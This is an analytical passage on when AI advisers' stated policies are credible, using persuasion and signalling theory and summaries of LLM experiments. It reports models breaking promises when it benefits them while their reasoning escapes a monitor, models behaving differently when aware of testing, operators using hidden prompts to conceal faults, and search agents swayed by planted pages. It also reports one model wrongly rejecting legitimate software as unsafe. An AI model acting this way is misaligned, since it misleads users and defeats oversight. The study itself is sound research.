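An AI adviser is committed to a rule only if no one is free to choose its message once the state is known. It can speak after seeing the facts and still be committed, just as the prosecutor is committed even though the forensic laboratory reports after running its tests. Fixed weights don't guarantee commitment. Suppose one program recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, while another works out which letter is most likely to get each student hired. Both have fixed weights, but the second behaves like a professor without commitment,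 and a recruiter who knows this will ignore its letters. A company gains from commitment only if it can train the first kind of program and convince recruiters that it has done so.

The experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues is closer to commitment in one respect, because they fit their receiver to a log of the sender's messages and it learns the policy the sender actually uses. A biased sender does best against such a receiver by revealing everything, as it does under commitment.

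### What commitment requires

A sender is committed to a policy only if the receiver knows the policy and the sender cannot change it after seeing the state.

An AI's weights stay fixed only until the next version. A company cannot retrain its AI between a user's question about a used car and the answer. But some facts stay relevant for years, such as a side effect of the company's own drug, and a company that learns of one can train the next version to play it down. Users also can't read an AI's policy from its weights, so they have to learn it from the AI's behaviour. In one version of Collina and colleagues' model, the user tries out each adviser and then chooses the one with the best average results. This works only if the adviser behaves the same way after the trial.

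The weights are also only part of the policy. Most deployed models receive a system prompt, text that the operator places before the conversation and usually hides from the user. A shop that discovers a faulty batch on Monday can tell its assistant on Tuesday not to mention faults. The weights stay the same, but the sender has changed the policy after seeing the state, and the customer doesn't know.

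In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge does not cover other companies' products built on the same models. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lets these companies explicitly ask for a particular point of view. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the "red line" pledges, including this one, unchanged.

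Published rules like these are the closest thing users have to a known signalling policy. The October version lists honesty and transparency among its five core values, but OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In its March account, the company said that training can lag behind the document, accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

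A receiver can't tell from an average like this where the failures occur. Suppose a professor promises honest letters but recommends 13 per cent of weak students. If these students are chosen at random, a recommended student is still strong with probability 1/(1 + 0.26), or about 79 per cent. If they all come from the one course a recruiter hires from, that course's letters may be useless to the recruiter.

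The rules also change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the previous version of the manual dated from 18 August, ten weeks before the new one. Among other changes, the new version made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which an explicit instruction can override.

### Audits by sampling

An auditor can compare an adviser's messages with its announced policy, but the result depends on what the auditor can see. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) considers a receiver who sees only how often each message occurs. Suppose 30 per cent of a dealer's used cars are good, and the announced inspection passes all of these and 3/7 of the bad ones, so that 60 per cent of cars pass. The dealer could instead fail every good car and pass 6/7 of the bad ones without changing the pass rate. A dealer who would rather keep the good cars gains from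 this swap, so a buyer who sees only the pass rate has no reason to trust the inspection.

The professor has no such temptation, because every hire is worth one point, whichever student gets the job. Counting the letters is therefore enough to hold the professor to the optimal committed policy of recommending eight students in twelve. Counting works less well for an adviser that cares which cases get the favourable message, such as a shopping assistant that earns most from the products that are hardest to sell.

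An auditor who learns the true state in each sampled case can catch swaps, but may miss rare lies. An adviser that lies in one case in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of passing an audit of a hundred random cases. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* says that testers may find it harder to elicit the behaviour they are looking for as models become more aware of their situation, and suggests that monitoring after deployment could help. Some promised behaviours may also go untested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses destructive actions on data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

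### Reputation across repeated dealings

Commitment may not be necessary if the sender has enough to lose. Lorè and colleagues list reputation and a reliable history among the things that can make cheap talk credible.

Suppose the professor's students apply one at a time, and the recruiter eventually finds out whether each hire was strong. The recruiter trusts the letters until the first bad hire and never again. With honest letters, each future student is worth an average of 1/3 to the professor. A false letter for a weak student brings 1 now but forfeits all later payoffs. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, honesty is at least as good for the professor as lying when the professor expects at least three more students. If a false letter brought 10 instead of 1, the professor would have to expect at least thirty more students.

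Reputation supports full honesty more easily than it supports the professor's optimal committed policy. If the professor promised honest letters, one bad hire shows that the promise was broken. If the professor announced that half of the weak students would get letters, the recruiter expects some bad hires and has to count them to notice when there are too many.

A language model that advises millions of people could build up a record quickly, but only if users find out how its advice turned out and share it. This is easier with advice about buying a car than with medical advice, because a patient may never learn whether another treatment would have worked better. Updating the model also makes its old record less informative. The developer's record lasts longer than any one version's, and GovAI suggests using it to judge whether an incident is isolated or part of a wider problem. Neither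 record helps hold a developer to a rule if it expects to leave the market soon.

### When the rule holds only some of the time

Most of these arrangements bind the sender imperfectly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender that publicly announces a policy but follows it only with a known probability, called its credibility. Otherwise, it sees the state and sends whatever message it likes, and the receiver can't tell which happened. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion when credibility is 1 and to cheap talk when it is 0.

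In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the central bank reports on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm's profits are as follows:

| Investment | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, none if it is below 1/4, and a small one in between. Without a report, it makes a small investment and expects a profit of 1/4.

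If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best policy is a report that reads "good" in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones. The firm then puts the probability of a good economy at 3/4 after "good" and 1/4 after "bad". It invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad", so the average is 1.5. The firm's expected profit is still 1/4.

Now suppose the bank's credibility is 2/3, so the leader dictates one report in three and always makes it read "good". With the same official policy, "good" would appear in 5/6 of good economies and 1/2 of bad ones. The probability of a good economy after "good" would then be 5/8, which is too low for a large investment. The leader therefore does best to order fully honest official reports. "Good" then appears in every good economy and a third of bad ones, which brings the probability back to 3/4. The firm invests 2 after "good" and nothing after "bad". Average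 investment is 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

If credibility falls slightly below 2/3, a report of "good" can't persuade the firm to make a large investment, even if official reports are fully honest. The leader then gains nothing by giving useful information, and the firm goes back to a small investment.

| Bank's credibility | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
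| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| just below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm gains from a less credible bank because a fully credible one would sometimes report bad news when the economy is good. As credibility falls, the leader has to commission official reports that are more honest, to keep the good news believable. Lipnowski and colleagues show that this can happen quite generally when a fully credible sender would hide useful information in its bad news.

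The recruiter can be sure that a student without a letter is weak. Suppose the professor follows the announced policy with probability c and otherwise recommends everyone. Even if the announced policy is to recommend only strong students, a share 1 − c of weak students get letters, and the recruiter stops hiring when this share exceeds one half. If c is at least 1/2, the professor can adjust the announced policy so that exactly half of the weak students get letters, and earn the usual 2/3. If c is below 1/2, the professor gets 0, and the recruiter gets 0 in both cases.

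Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden drops like these occur, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender benefits from commitment. The drops rarely occur at full credibility, so a tiny doubt about a well-trusted adviser usually does little damage. Lipnowski and colleagues also cite Min's result that in the Crawford-Sobel game, even a small chance that the sender is committed helps both agents.

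### Advisers that state their own rule

In all these cases, the receiver knows the announced policy and how likely the sender is to follow it. A language model can also just describe its policy in conversation, and *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of doing so.

In one of their scenarios, Alice wants Bob to try vertical farming. The method works with probability 0.8, and Bob gains 1 unit if it works and loses 5 if it doesn't. Without advice, his expected payoff from trying it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so he declines. Alice might state that she always recommends the method if it will work, and 30 per cent of the time if it won't. If she follows this rule, Bob's expected payoff from accepting her recommendation is (0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 5)/0.86 ≈ 0.58. But nothing binds her to the rule, and if she always recommends the method, his expected payoff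 from accepting is still −0.2.

He and colleagues tested eight models as persuaders and five as receivers in 100 test scenarios. When the persuader was DeepSeek-V3.1 and knew the probabilities and payoffs, receivers accepted 98 per cent of the time if the message stated a rule and showed the calculation, 83 per cent if it made the same case in everyday language, and 58 per cent if it used ordinary persuasion. In a separate test, 25 AI researchers compared messages without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred the two rule-based methods 63 per cent of the time.

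The stated rule seems to have mattered less than these figures suggest. Removing it from the messages with calculations lowered acceptance only from 98 to 95 per cent. In another test, receivers who had been told about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 per cent of messages with correct calculations, 75 per cent with irrelevant ones and 56 per cent with wrong ones. Errors therefore made receivers less likely to accept, but much of the calculations' effect may have come from making the messages look authoritative. The success rate also measures only acceptance, not whether the persuader followed its stated rule or the receiver benefited.

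He and colleagues recognise that a receiver has no reason to believe a stated rule, and that any proof of it would also need proof. They argue that admitting to some dishonesty is more believable than claiming perfect honesty. They may be right about the psychology, but the admission is cheap talk too. Alice could admit to recommending the method in up to 80 per cent of the cases where it won't work, and Bob would still be willing to accept if he believed her. A persuader that always recommends the method would also be willing to make that admission.

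### Promises that models break

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep public promises when they would gain by breaking them. They used nine models, six games, and groups of three to five players. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. With three players, each token contributed returns only half a token to its owner. A model that has promised to contribute all five therefore gains by keeping its tokens, but the group as a whole ends up with less.

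The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average, from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9 per cent of the time when breaking a promise would benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it would benefit them but harm the group. Shi and colleagues also had another model grade the written reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of cases showed little or no recognition that a promise was being broken. A monitor that searches the reasoning for deceptive plans would probably miss many of these cases.

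The experiment made breaking promises easy. The researchers assigned the promises, told the models to maximise their own payoff, and had them play each game only once, with no penalty for breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues expect models would also break promises they had chosen themselves, but a model might well keep those more often. The promises were also about actions in a game, whereas an adviser's rule is about how its messages depend on the facts.

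Neither experiment tested whether a model would break its own stated signalling rule when tempted. Together, though, they give a receiver good reason to treat a stated rule as another unverified claim. Receivers often accepted messages that came with such a rule, and models often broke promises when nothing enforced them.

How much trust a receiver needs depends on the rule. Suppose Bob thinks Alice follows her stated rule with probability c and otherwise always recommends the method. With the 30 per cent rule, she recommends it in a fraction 0.3c + (1 − c) of the cases where it won't work. Bob does at least as well by accepting as by refusing if this fraction is at most 0.8, so c needs to be only about 0.29. If Alice instead states the 80 per cent rule, Bob breaks even only when c is 1, so any doubt should make him refuse. Bob can't work out c for Alice from the broken-promise rates. He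 would need evidence about how she has advised people before, or about what she stands to lose by lying to him.

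## Evidence, costly signals and receivers that check

Bob couldn't rely on Alice's stated rule because he couldn't check it. Other claims come with proof. A car dealer can show a service record, and a language model can link to the page its answer relies on. An adviser that can prove its claims may still leave out whatever doesn't suit it, but a receiver who asks why something is missing can often work out the answer.

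### What silence reveals

Suppose a dealer's cars are equally likely to be worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 or £4,000. The dealer has a certificate for each car that proves its value, and can show it for free or hide it, but can't forge one. Buyers compete, so each car sells for its average value given what the buyers know. The dealer wants a high price for every car, so cheap talk would convey nothing and every car would sell for £2,500.

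Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 why proof changes this. If cars sold without showing a certificate fetched 2.5, the dealer would show the certificates of all cars worth 3 or 4. Buyers would realise that any other car was worth 1 or 2, and would pay only 1.5 for it. The dealer would then show the certificates of cars worth 2 as well, leaving only the worst cars to be sold without one, at a price of 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

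Vague claims don't help the dealer either. If the dealer proves only that a car is worth at least 2, a buyer who assumes the worst will pay 2, so a dealer whose car is worth more gains by proving its exact value.

The buyers learn everything, even though the dealer made no commitment and has no interest in common with them. In the letter example, a professor who could attach proof of a student's strength would do so for every strong student, and the recruiter would get the full 1/3. The professor would also get 1/3, half of what the professor gets under the best committed policy. The professor would like to promise to keep some proof hidden, but would break the promise whenever a strong student applied.

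### Why senders still hide things

Unravelling requires buyers to know that the dealer has the certificate. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't know this, the dealer can gain by hiding certificates for low-value cars. Take eight cars, two each worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, with only one of each pair certified. Buyers can't tell whether a missing certificate is hidden or never existed. If the dealer hides the certificates of the cars worth 1 and 2, buyers see six cars without one: the four uncertified cars, worth 10 in total, and the two hidden ones, worth 3. Each of the six sells for their average value, 13/6, or about 2.17. A certified car worth 2 therefore sells for more if the dealer hides its certificate, while a car worth 3 sells for more if the dealer shows it. The dealer shows the certificate for a car worth 2 only if at least two thirds of all cars have one.

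When an AI adviser recommends a medicine and mentions no side effects, users often can't tell whether it found none, never looked, or left them out. A log of the documents it opened would help them rule out some of these explanations. Proof that costs too much has a similar effect to missing proof. If buyers will pay at least 1 for a car without a certificate, a dealer won't pay more than 1 to certify a car worth 2, because the certificate could raise the price by at most 1.

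Unravelling also fails if buyers don't consider why a certificate is missing. If they assume that any car without one is average, they pay 2.5 thousand pounds for it. The dealer then hides the certificates of all cars worth 1 or 2, and buyers pay 2.5 for cars worth 1.5 on average. The dealer's policy misleads them even though every certificate they see is genuine. They lose an average of £500 per car across the whole stock, whereas they would have broken even with no certificates at all.

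Sceptical buyers partly protect naive ones. If the dealer can't tell them apart and fewer than half of buyers are naive, the dealer earns more by showing the certificate of a car worth 2 than by hiding it, so naive buyers overpay only for the worst cars. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that senders withheld unfavourable information and that many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

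### Signals that cost the wrong sender more

Some facts can't be certified. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows how a sender can still make a claim credible by doing something that would be harder if the claim were false. Suppose half of all workers are able and worth 2 to an employer, the rest are worth 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A course that teaches nothing useful takes effort equivalent to 0.6 in wages for an able worker and 1.4 for a less able one.

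If employers pay 2 to workers who took the course and 1 to the others, the course raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs an able worker 0.6, for a gain of 0.4, but it would cost a less able worker 1.4, for a loss of 0.4. Only able workers take it, so employers are right to treat it as a sign of ability. If the course cost everyone 0.6, everyone would take it and employers would learn nothing from it.

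The signal is also wasteful. Without the course, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5. With it, able workers end up with 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the others with 1, so both groups are worse off. Employers gain only if they can use what they learn, for example by giving able workers different jobs.

Text used to be a signal a little like Spence's course, because a long, well-organised application took more effort from someone with little to say. A language model can write one as easily for a weak candidate as for a strong one. Making the model spend more computing time on each message wouldn't help, because a misleading message would still take no more time than an honest one.

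A guarantee could restore the difference. Suppose a shopping assistant earns its operator a commission of 10 per sale, and the operator promises to pay the customer 50 if the product fails within a year. If good products fail 4 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent, the guarantee costs 2 on average for a good product and 20 for a bad one. The operator then earns an average of 8 when the assistant recommends a good product and loses 10 when it recommends a bad one. The operator bears the loss, not the model, so this works only if the customer can make the operator pay and the operator has designed the assistant to take such losses into account.

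Penalties for provably false claims work in the same way, because only liars risk paying them. They require someone to do the checking.

### A game with a limited budget for checks

Most real advice mixes claims that a receiver can check with claims that it can't. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested language models on this kind of advice in a game called MixTalk. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. Half of them are checkable. In the used-car version, for example, the buyer can check how complete the service record is but not how reliable the car will be. A car with a more complete record tends to be more reliable, so checking the record also gives the buyer some evidence about reliability.

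The sender chooses which facts to state and what scores to claim, and adds a short written statement. The receiver can then make two to eight checks, depending on the version, and some are unreliable. Finally, it estimates every score, including those the sender left out. The receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus what it spent on checks. The sender wants accurate estimates of some facts and high estimates of others. It pays a fee for each claim, true or false, and loses its whole reward for that round if a fully reliable check contradicts any of its claims. Both know all these rules, including each other's aims.

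The penalty is severe. If an honest message would earn the sender 0.50 before fees and one lie would raise that to 0.55, lying benefits the sender only when the chance of being caught is below 1 in 11.

Five models played both roles against each other and against themselves, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each size. These are the averages for the games with 12 facts:

| Model | Payoff as sender | Facts omitted | False claims, checkable | False claims, uncheckable | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy | Spent on checks |
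|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The columns for omissions and false claims give more weight to facts that matter more to the sender. False claims also count for more the further they are from the truth.

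Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, but their five models are too few to establish a general trade-off. On ratings that combine both sizes of game, the best senders were Grok and Kimi, followed by GPT-5 mini and Gemini. The best receivers were Gemini and GPT-5 mini, followed by Grok and Kimi. The rank correlation between the two roles is −0.8 for these four models, but +0.1 when GPT-4.1 mini, which came last in both roles, is included.

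All five receivers were about equally accurate, scoring between 0.83 and 0.86 in the smaller games and between 0.75 and 0.77 in the larger ones, so gullibility does not explain why some did poorly. Their payoffs differed because some lost far more of their payoff to checks. GPT-4.1 mini lost so much this way that it would have done better to make no checks and accept some loss of accuracy.

Checking less can lead a model to reject more true claims. GPT-5 mini, which checked little, rejected claims on facts that carried 56 per cent of the weight in its score, and two fifths of those claims were true. GPT-4.1 mini, which checked more, rejected claims on facts that carried 42 per cent of the weight, and only about an eighth of those claims were true. GPT-4.1 mini's extra checks apparently helped it tell true claims from false ones, but not enough to justify making them.

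Mahmud and colleagues added a summary of the tournament's best checking habits to Grok's prompt, along with a spending cap. Grok's payoff as a receiver then rose by 0.8 per cent in the smaller games and 6.5 per cent in the larger ones, mainly because it spent less.

Lying gained the senders surprisingly little. GPT-4.1 mini made no false claims and left out about half of the facts, yet it earned only 0.06 less than the best sender in the smaller games and 0.09 less in the larger ones. Kimi's false claims helped it in the smaller games, but receivers caught them more often in the larger ones.

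Mahmud and colleagues then replayed one pairing, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. Under cheap talk, with no checks and no fees for claims, Grok's false claims increased sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the true score of any fact the sender mentioned, false claims nearly disappeared and Grok left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver was most accurate under these disclosure rules and least accurate under cheap talk. Removing the fees may explain part of the increase in false claims. Another pairing might also have behaved differently.

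In theory, senders would stop omitting facts if receivers treated omissions as bad news, but the models mostly didn't treat them that way. In the main tournament's larger games, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the omitted facts at almost exactly their prior average, as the naive car buyers did. This isn't clearly a mistake in MixTalk, where a sender may leave out a good score to save the fee. It would be a mistake under the disclosure rules if mentioning a fact were free.

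### Search agents that believe what they read

A language model that searches the web for a user acts as a receiver when it reads pages by authors with unknown aims, and as a sender when it turns them into a recommendation. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how easily misleading pages affect that recommendation. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and inserted pages promoting a particular product or service into real search results.

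The models recommended the promoted product in 13.4 per cent of cases on average. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions to the model almost never worked, while pages that resembled ordinary evidence worked much more often. In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, several different sources in agreement were more persuasive than one, but repeating a single source made little difference.

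Agreement between sources should persuade a careful reader only if the sources are independent. Suppose each source is three times as likely to praise a good product as a bad one. If three independent sources praise a product, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of 27. If one person wrote all three, the odds rise by a factor of only 3. The models that failed seem to have counted separate pages as separate evidence without checking who wrote them.

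Instructions to scrutinise and compare sources reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the three models Chen and colleagues tested with these instructions, the rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent, from 20.1 to 12.9, and from 17.4 to 6.1. Asking a model to review its own answer may not help much. On consumer technology questions where the manipulation had succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that didn't know about the manipulation rated them at 0.30.

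A model can also resist manipulation by rejecting too much. Chen and colleagues asked the two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. With unmanipulated search results, GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten cases well. Claude gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. With manipulated results, Claude always rejected the invented add-on, while GPT-5.4 mini always recommended it. GPT-5.4 mini had done few searches in the main test and probably relied on what it already knew, which would help little with unfamiliar software.

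Success rates for manipulation therefore need to be read alongside a measure of how often the same model rejects good information.

### Receivers that react too much or too little

Economists often describe such errors with a formula that David Grether introduced. It adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

P(s | m) is proportional to P(m | s)^β × P(s)^α

With α = β = 1 this is the ordinary rule. A receiver with β below 1 reacts too little to messages, and one with β above 1 reacts too much. A receiver with α below 1 underweights the prior. The recruiter who forgot that weak students are twice as common had α = 0.

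In the letter example, all strong students and a share q of weak ones get letters. The recruiter's odds that a recommended student is strong are then (1/q)^β × (1/2)^α, and the recruiter hires if these are at least 1. The professor can therefore recommend a share of weak students up to q = 2^(−α/β). A committed professor who knows α and β will go exactly that far:

| Recruiter | α | β | Weak students recommended | Professor's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
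|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reacts too little to letters | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Reacts too much to letters | 1 | 2 | 71% | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| Gives the prior too little weight | 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 0.80 | −0.14 |

The recruiter who reacts too little does better than the one who reasons correctly, because the professor has to write more honest letters to get anyone hired. If the professor's policy were fixed, reacting too little would only make the recruiter miss some good students. Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang proved in 2022 that, for any two different errors of this kind, neither is better for the sender in every persuasion problem, at least if each error can be reversed to recover the correct posterior.

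Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used this formula and others to make language models reason like different kinds of people. They had models decide whether to convict in cases from the trial records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, as evidence arrived in three rounds. The models convicted more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. Part of this gap is reasonable, because a model that has seen only the strongest evidence should be more inclined to convict. But by the last round the evidence is the same in either order, so a correct reasoner would reach the same verdict.

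Cheng and colleagues also fitted α, β and a threshold for conviction to the verdicts in each of 446 historical court sessions, which covered 56,623 cases. For ten of these sessions, they tested several models with either the fitted numbers or a written description of the court's character. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80 per cent of the real verdicts when given the numbers and 71 per cent when given the descriptions. Four other models did about 5 or 6 percentage points better with the numbers, while two Llama models did slightly worse. Because the numbers were fitted to verdicts from the same sessions, the test is better evidence that the formula can summarise a court's habits than that it can predict new verdicts.

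A safety test that uses only careful simulated receivers can miss a model's success at persuading others. Claude Sonnet 4 played two games, one about persuading another model to hand over money and one about steering what the other model says. In both, it had little success with receivers instructed to follow Bayes' rule but often succeeded with receivers that followed other rules, especially Grether's.

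### How people respond

Human receivers seem to respond strongly to the number of claims they hear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted in writing with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which. The AI systems moved opinions on British policy questions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7.

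The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters came largely from the volume of text. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell how accurate the claims were, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

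A long list of claims from an advocate should count for less than the same list from a neutral source. Most policy questions have hundreds of facts on each side, so an AI system instructed to argue for one side can always find 37 in its favour. The length of the list is weak evidence of which side is right, and the most useful information may be what the list leaves out. But the experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether their new opinions were better. Some of the movement may have been a sensible response to facts they hadn't known.

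The persuasion also affected behaviour. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. But among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

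The evidence is mixed on whether telling people about the sender's aim helps them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, while forbidding it to use facts and reasoned counterarguments greatly weakened its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people in which a general warning gave some protection. People could be responding reasonably in both cases, because a checkable fact is equally good evidence whoever mentions it, but an advocate's choice of political arguments should be given less weight.

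People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

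These figures don't show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and many users may rarely have discussed economic policy with it. The open conversation was entirely about the policy and came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect probably had little time to fade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Their reasoning is weaker for subjects that users raise themselves, such as which product to buy.

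## Consulting several advisers with different biases

A user who suspects that a chatbot favours one product can ask another chatbot that has reason to favour a rival product. The second chatbot may mention facts that the first left out. It may also make the first one more honest, because hiding those facts no longer works as well.

### Two models with rival sponsors

Suppose a doctor chooses between drugs A and B for each patient. Drug A is better for 60 per cent of patients, and B for the rest. Two medical models can identify the better drug for each patient, but the doctor can't. The doctor gets a payoff of 1 when a patient receives the better drug. Each model also gets that 1, plus another 3 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Both models commit to signalling policies that the doctor knows.

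If the doctor can consult only A's model, that model does best by revealing nothing. The doctor then prescribes A to everyone and is right 60 per cent of the time. If the doctor can consult only B's model, that model does best by recommending B for everyone who needs B and for two thirds of those who need A. Half of these recommendations are right, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them. The doctor is again right 60 per cent of the time.

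If the doctor consults both models and they keep these policies, the doctor prescribes A to only 20 per cent of patients, which gives A's model 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 per patient. A's model would get 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 if it revealed everything.

The doctor always prescribes exactly one of the two drugs, so the models' payoffs add up to twice the doctor's payoff plus 3. If the doctor makes any mistakes, this total is below 5. Either model could raise it to 5 by revealing everything, and the outcome would be the same whichever model did so, so at least one of them would gain by doing it. The doctor therefore always prescribes the better drug in every equilibrium.

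### The weighted-sum condition

Collina and colleagues use a medical example like this one to motivate a general theory. Let u(a, s) be the user's payoff and v₁(a, s), …, vₖ(a, s) the payoffs of k advisers. The condition is that there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

|w₁v₁(a, s) + … + wₖvₖ(a, s) + c − u(a, s)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state s. The error ε measures how far the user's payoff is from a weighted sum of the advisers' payoffs. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum lies in what mathematicians call the convex hull of the advisers' payoffs. In the drug example, both weights are 1/2 and ε is 0.

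The condition doesn't require any single adviser to share the user's goals, or anyone to know the weights. Adding an adviser never makes the condition harder to meet, because the new adviser's weight can be 0.

The condition fails when all the advisers are biased in the same direction. Suppose a generic drug that no sponsor promotes is best for some patients. Each model gets a payoff of 1 if the doctor prescribes it. Splitting those patients evenly between drugs A and B would give each model 1.5 on average, so both would gain if the doctor never heard about the generic.

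### Three theorems

Collina and colleagues compare the user's payoff with V, the payoff the user would get from a single adviser with exactly the user's goal. In their model, the advisers commit to rules for continuing any conversation, and the theorems cover every equilibrium among the advisers.

In the first theorem, a strategic user knows all these rules, questions every adviser in the best possible way and draws correct conclusions. This user gets at least V − 2ε. The theorem assumes that an adviser with the user's goal could enable the user to identify the best action, given everything the user and the advisers know. Under this assumption, the user takes the same action whichever adviser switches to honesty.

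The second theorem covers a user who doesn't plan the conversation but honestly reports in each round how good each action currently looks. At the end, the user picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated payoff), like the error-prone user choosing a flag for a terminal command. An adviser with the user's goal now only needs to bring these estimates close to the truth. It is enough for this that the user's and the advisers' information are substitutes, meaning each is worth less to someone who already has the other.

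Compared with having all the information and choosing perfectly, this user loses at most 2ε, plus ln(number of actions)/λ for imprecise choices, plus an estimation error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer. But the bound on the estimation error shrinks so slowly that, with two actions, it stays above 1 until the conversation has lasted more than a billion rounds. Payoffs in the theorem run from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing for a conversation of realistic length, although the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

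In the third theorem, the user tries every adviser, works out the expected payoff from each, and then consults only the best one. This user gets at least V − 2ε without any further assumption about what each party knows. The rejected advisers still care about what the user does.

The proof is short. Suppose the user got less than V − 2ε in some equilibrium. Any adviser could then switch to the policy that an adviser with the user's goal would use, and the user would choose it. Write Vᵢ for adviser i's average payoff in the equilibrium and Vᵢ* for its average payoff after such a switch. No adviser gains by switching, so Vᵢ* ≤ Vᵢ for every i, and therefore

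Σ wᵢVᵢ* ≤ Σ wᵢVᵢ.

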